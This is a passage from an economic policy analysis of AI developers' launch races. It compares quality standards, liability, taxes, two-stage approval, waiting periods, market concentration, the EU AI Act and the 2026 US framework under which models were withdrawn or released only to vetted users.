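A quality standard also has an advantage over a fixed date when developers work at different speeds. Suppose developer B works at half of A's speed, and the law requires a quality of 0.55. A reaches that quality in month 4 and B in month 8 at the earliest. Since B can't launch before then, A can keep improving its model almost as long as it would with no rival. If the law instead let everyone launch from month 4, A would launch that month.

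All this requires a standard that regulators can measure. Qi notes that the European bodies writing technical standards for AI have repeatedly fallen behind, and that a standard nobody can define precisely may delay launches rather than make them safer. When even the developer does not know whether its model is safe, the law can only require certain tests, and the result depends on how many unsafe models those tests catch.

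### Liability

Making developers pay for harm seems the obvious remedy for the second problem. How much they should pay depends on how much of the benefit they receive. In the model by Choi and colleagues, where C is the customers' gain for each unit of profit and D the harm to society, a lone developer makes the choice that is best for society if its liability is

L = D / (1 + C).

If D is 20 and C is 3, L is 5. The developer receives a quarter of the total benefit, so it should pay for a quarter of the harm. In a single period without tests, it then launches if the probability that the model is unsafe is below 1/6, or about 17%, which is also society's break-even point. If it had to pay for the full harm of 20, it would launch only if that probability were below 5%, and would withhold many models that were worth the risk.

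This liability does not stop the race. L was already 5 in the earlier example with perfect tests and a leader's share of 0.70, and both developers still launched early. The larger market share from launching early matters only if both models are safe. Nobody owes damages in that case, so L does not affect the gain. With C at 3 and D at 20, the rush leaves the two developers worse off by 0.2 in total and society worse off by 0.8.

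Higher liability could stop this rush by making a first-period launch more expensive. Launching ahead of a waiting rival is no longer profitable when L exceeds 5.44. Each developer might still launch because it fears the other will, and that equilibrium disappears only when L exceeds 6.88. But a developer with no rival would then hold back at risks between 13% and 17%, where society would gain from an early launch. The right surcharge also depends on the leader's share, which courts would find hard to estimate.

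Tan argues that well-designed liability can deter unsafe launches of AGI even if the worst outcome is extinction. A shared disaster harms the leader and the follower alike, so it doesn't affect Tan's comparison between leading and following, but a payment that only the leader owes does. In the earlier example, leading was better than following by 70 and the risk of disaster was 20%, so removing the advantage would take a liability of more than 350, or three and a half times the assumed value of safe AGI.

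No court could collect such a sum after a disaster that destroyed the company, or everyone else. Tan answers that small and catastrophic failures have the same cause, and that a developer can't tell in advance which kind will occur. Fear of paying for the small ones would then deter both. This works only if small failures are likely enough, and the company rich enough, for the expected liability to exceed the prize.

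### Taxes, and approval in two stages

A tax can make developers account for harm before it happens. Qi considers a tax equal to the expected harm, scaled by the developer's market share. In the benchmark example with s = 0.60, this tax delays the first launch from month 2.6 to month 4.5 and the second from month 8.05 to month 9.3. The tax slows the race by making unfinished models more expensive to launch, but it does not end the race because the leader still gets the larger share. Qi therefore recommends combining a tax with a minimum standard.

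Taxes have a further weakness if developers are more optimistic than regulators. Suppose a launch would earn a developer 10 but might do harm of 100. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 20%, and the developer puts it at 5%. If the law makes the developer pay for harm after it occurs, the developer expects to pay 5 and launches, even though the regulator expects harm of 20.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that charging the tax in advance, at the regulator's estimate, only partly solves this. Their model has one developer, which can first release its AI to a limited number of users to learn about its risks. An optimistic developer expects the trial to clear the model for sale, so it values the trial more and makes it too large. Under one plausible setting of their formula, a developer that thinks the trial is twice as valuable relative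 to its cost makes it four times as large, up to the size at which it is sure to learn something.

The ideal tax would therefore differ according to each developer's optimism, which the regulator can't observe, so developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues propose a rule in two stages instead. The regulator first permits a full launch or limits it to a certain number of users. It then uses the results to approve a wider launch or order a withdrawal. The rule gives the best outcome in their model without requiring the regulator to know what developers believe. It also works when a developer can't pay more than it has earned from sales.

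*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, favoured a different policy. It found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome if tests were cheap. The ranking of these policies therefore depends on the model's assumptions. Guerreiro and colleagues say that liability does well when developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is small and courts can trace harm to a particular model.

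Neither version includes a rival. A limit on users would reduce what a developer could gain during the trial by being first, so it might slow a race as well. But if regulators took applications in the order they arrived, developers could race to apply.

### Waiting periods

Qi's best-known claim about regulation is that a mandatory waiting period would be counterproductive in this kind of race. In his version, a developer submits its model for review, cannot change it during the review, and launches it Δ months later. He argues that developers will submit Δ months earlier to keep their place. With a two-month review, the first developer in the benchmark example would submit in month 0.6, at a quality of 0.11, and still launch in month 2.6.

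The payoffs he writes down do not support this. A leader that submits in month a earns

s × e^(−r(a + Δ)) × q(a),

and a follower, which submits at its best date of month 8.05, earns

(1 − s) × e^(−rΔ) × 0.535.

The review multiplies both payoffs by e^(−rΔ). Setting them equal and cancelling that factor leaves s × V(a) = (1 − s) × 0.535, the same condition as without a review. Qi derives this condition in the preprint's appendix but then concludes that the submission date moves forward by Δ, which does not follow.

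The first developer should therefore submit in month 2.6 and launch in month 4.6, and the second launches in month 10.05. In this model, a waiting period alone doesn't change the quality of the AI systems, but the delay reduces each developer's earnings by about 10%.

A legally required delay can still be useful if something happens during the wait, such as testing. Qi's model has no tests that could reveal a dangerous flaw, but the perfect-testing example from Choi and colleagues does. In that example, a ban on launches in period 1 makes both developers test first. Each then earns 0.88 instead of 0.78, and society avoids the loss of 0.8. But the same ban would be harmful if the risk were low enough to make an immediate launch worthwhile.

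Qi limits the claim to cases where the review freezes the model, competition is intense and the benefits of being first arrive at submission instead of launch. When those benefits arrive at submission, the cancellation no longer holds, but the effect may be small. Suppose the leader's extra 20% of the market comes from customers who sign up when it submits, while all other income starts at launch. A two-month review then brings the first submission forward by only about four days.

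A larger backfire is possible in two other situations:

- The launch date is fixed, perhaps by a contract. The review then has to come out of development time. A developer committed to month 8.05 would submit two months earlier, at a quality of 0.70 instead of 0.80.
- The rule starts on a date that developers know in advance. If a two-month review applies from month 6, a lone developer earns 0.518 by launching just before then and 0.484 by waiting for its usual date and going through the review. It launches early, again at a quality of about 0.70.

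Letting developers improve their models during the wait would avoid the freeze, but it could make the rule ineffective. Qi expects that launches would then come Δ months later, with better models. However, developers could register two months before their planned launch and still launch in month 2.6. The wait would delay a launch only if it were longer than the time developers already planned to take before launching.

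A study could test this in China, where, according to Qi, generative AI services have had to pass a filing and security assessment before launch since August 2023. Comparing the quality of models at submission before and after the rule would show whether developers really submit worse ones, but the study would have to allow for the rapid progress of AI over the same period.

### Fewer developers, limits on computing power and a public developer

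Governments can also limit how many firms compete. The results of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues support having fewer firms. The order of policies also matters, because in their results extra resources can improve safety only when there are few firms. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors first and then supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and progress. Subsidizing an industry with many firms could reduce safety instead.

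They also see merit in a public developer that puts safety before speed. It could reach AGI more safely, and private firms would race less hard against a cautious rival. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that Switzerland is pursuing something similar. But this argument concerns the pace of development. In a launch race with two private developers, a patient public one would change little, because the private two would still rush against each other. The public developer would also have to stay cautious even when its government feared losing to another country.

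Reducing the number of developers weakens the race but doesn't make those that remain pay for the harm they cause. In the model by Choi and colleagues, even a monopoly launches too soon if its liability is too low. The models that favour fewer firms also leave out much of the harm that concentration would do. Qi's measure of welfare, for example, excludes prices, so it misses the higher prices a monopoly might charge.

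Some of these harms may be hard to reverse. RAND describes a "decisive economic advantage", in which a leading company's capabilities, sales and investment reinforce each other until its rivals cannot catch up. A government that allowed a merger to slow a race might be unable to restore competition later. Choi and colleagues also warn of a single point of failure. If banks, hospitals and public agencies all depend on the same few models, one flaw could disrupt all of them at once.

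Choi and colleagues recommend almost the opposite policy. They would shrink the first-mover advantage by supporting models with downloadable weights, which give customers an alternative to the leader. They would also give academic researchers more computing power and data so that AI developers rely less on the same methods, because similar technology makes a rush more likely in the paper's game-theoretic model.

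Downloadable models could have the opposite effect before they are released. Qi expects a leader to launch sooner if it foresees a free alternative, while it can still collect the income. Released weights also can't be withdrawn if they turn out to be dangerous. A safer way to get some of the same benefit would be to make switching easier, for example by letting customers move their data and settings to another provider.

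None of these models weighs the lower risk of having fewer developers against higher prices, dependence on one supplier and political power. They give authorities a reason to consider safety when reviewing a merger, but not to favor concentration in general.

### Europe's duties on the largest models

The European Union's AI Act took effect in August 2024, and its requirements start in stages. Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations have extra duties, including running adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and reporting serious incidents. Qi reports that by mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above this threshold, from 12 developers.

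Qi treats these duties as a minimum standard, but they are closer to a testing requirement, because a developer can run an evaluation without reaching any particular score. They would slow a race only to the extent that the tests take a minimum time or regulators make developers fix the problems the tests reveal. The threshold is based on the computing power used in training, which is easier to check than safety but is only a rough guide to it.

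Another limitation is that the Act applies only in Europe, so a developer can launch elsewhere first and secure its lead there. If most of the market is outside Europe, the first launch may come as early as it would have without the law.

Choi and colleagues nevertheless see a case for such rules, since governments have few ways to reduce a first-mover advantage directly. Guerreiro and colleagues note that the Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials before full deployment and resemble the first stage of their proposal. But the European Commission has proposed delaying parts of the Act until 2027, partly because of the same international competition that makes a rule useful.

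### The American framework of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. It asked agencies to design a voluntary framework by August. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* reports that the administration had considered a 90-day period.

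Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the order's statement that it creates no mandatory licence. An article in Just Security, a law journal, argued that the president could not have imposed one without authority from Congress. Even so, Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their launch schedules.

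If every leading developer took part, the 30 days would be a short waiting period. In the benchmark example, it would delay each launch by a month, cost each developer about 5% of its earnings and leave the submission dates unchanged. Its value would depend on what the government found in that month and whether the developer had to act on it.

Suppose only developer A takes part, the review freezes A's model, and B doesn't know when A submits. A's threat to launch first now comes a month later, so B can wait until just before month 3.6 and earn 0.257 instead of 0.214, while A's earnings fall to 0.204. The first launch is later and better, but because the developer that takes part loses and its rival gains, a voluntary scheme gives each developer a reason to stay out and let the others join.

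The administration soon departed from the text of the order. Lee (2026) recounts in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that on 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the administration forced the company to withdraw its two most powerful models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic later restored access.

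Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI confirmed that it would release its GPT-5.6 models first to a small number of users vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration and said such a process should not become the long-term default. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary programme had become a compulsory approval system.

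The limited release of GPT-5.6 looks like the first stage of the policy that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, but there is no known test for the second stage. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). If a developer doesn't know what would win approval, it can't tell which extra work would let it launch sooner.

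The threat of losing a launched model, as in the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, can slow a race, but how much depends on which developers face it. Suppose the first developer to launch in the benchmark example has a one-in-six chance of losing its whole market to the follower, while the follower faces no such risk. The first developer's expected share falls from 60% to 50%, which removes the reason to rush. If both developers face the same risk, regardless of launch order or quality, the first launch moves only from month 2.6 to about month 3.2.

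A threat to withdraw poorly tested models would work better, because a developer could reduce the danger of withdrawal by taking more time to test. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action against Anthropic arbitrary and suggested that it had more to do with the administration's long dispute with the company than with the model's risks. If developers come to believe that political relations decide which models stay on sale, they have more reason to seek favour in Washington than to spend another month on safety. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe launches, but that power could slow a race only if it applied to Anthropic's competitors on the same published terms.
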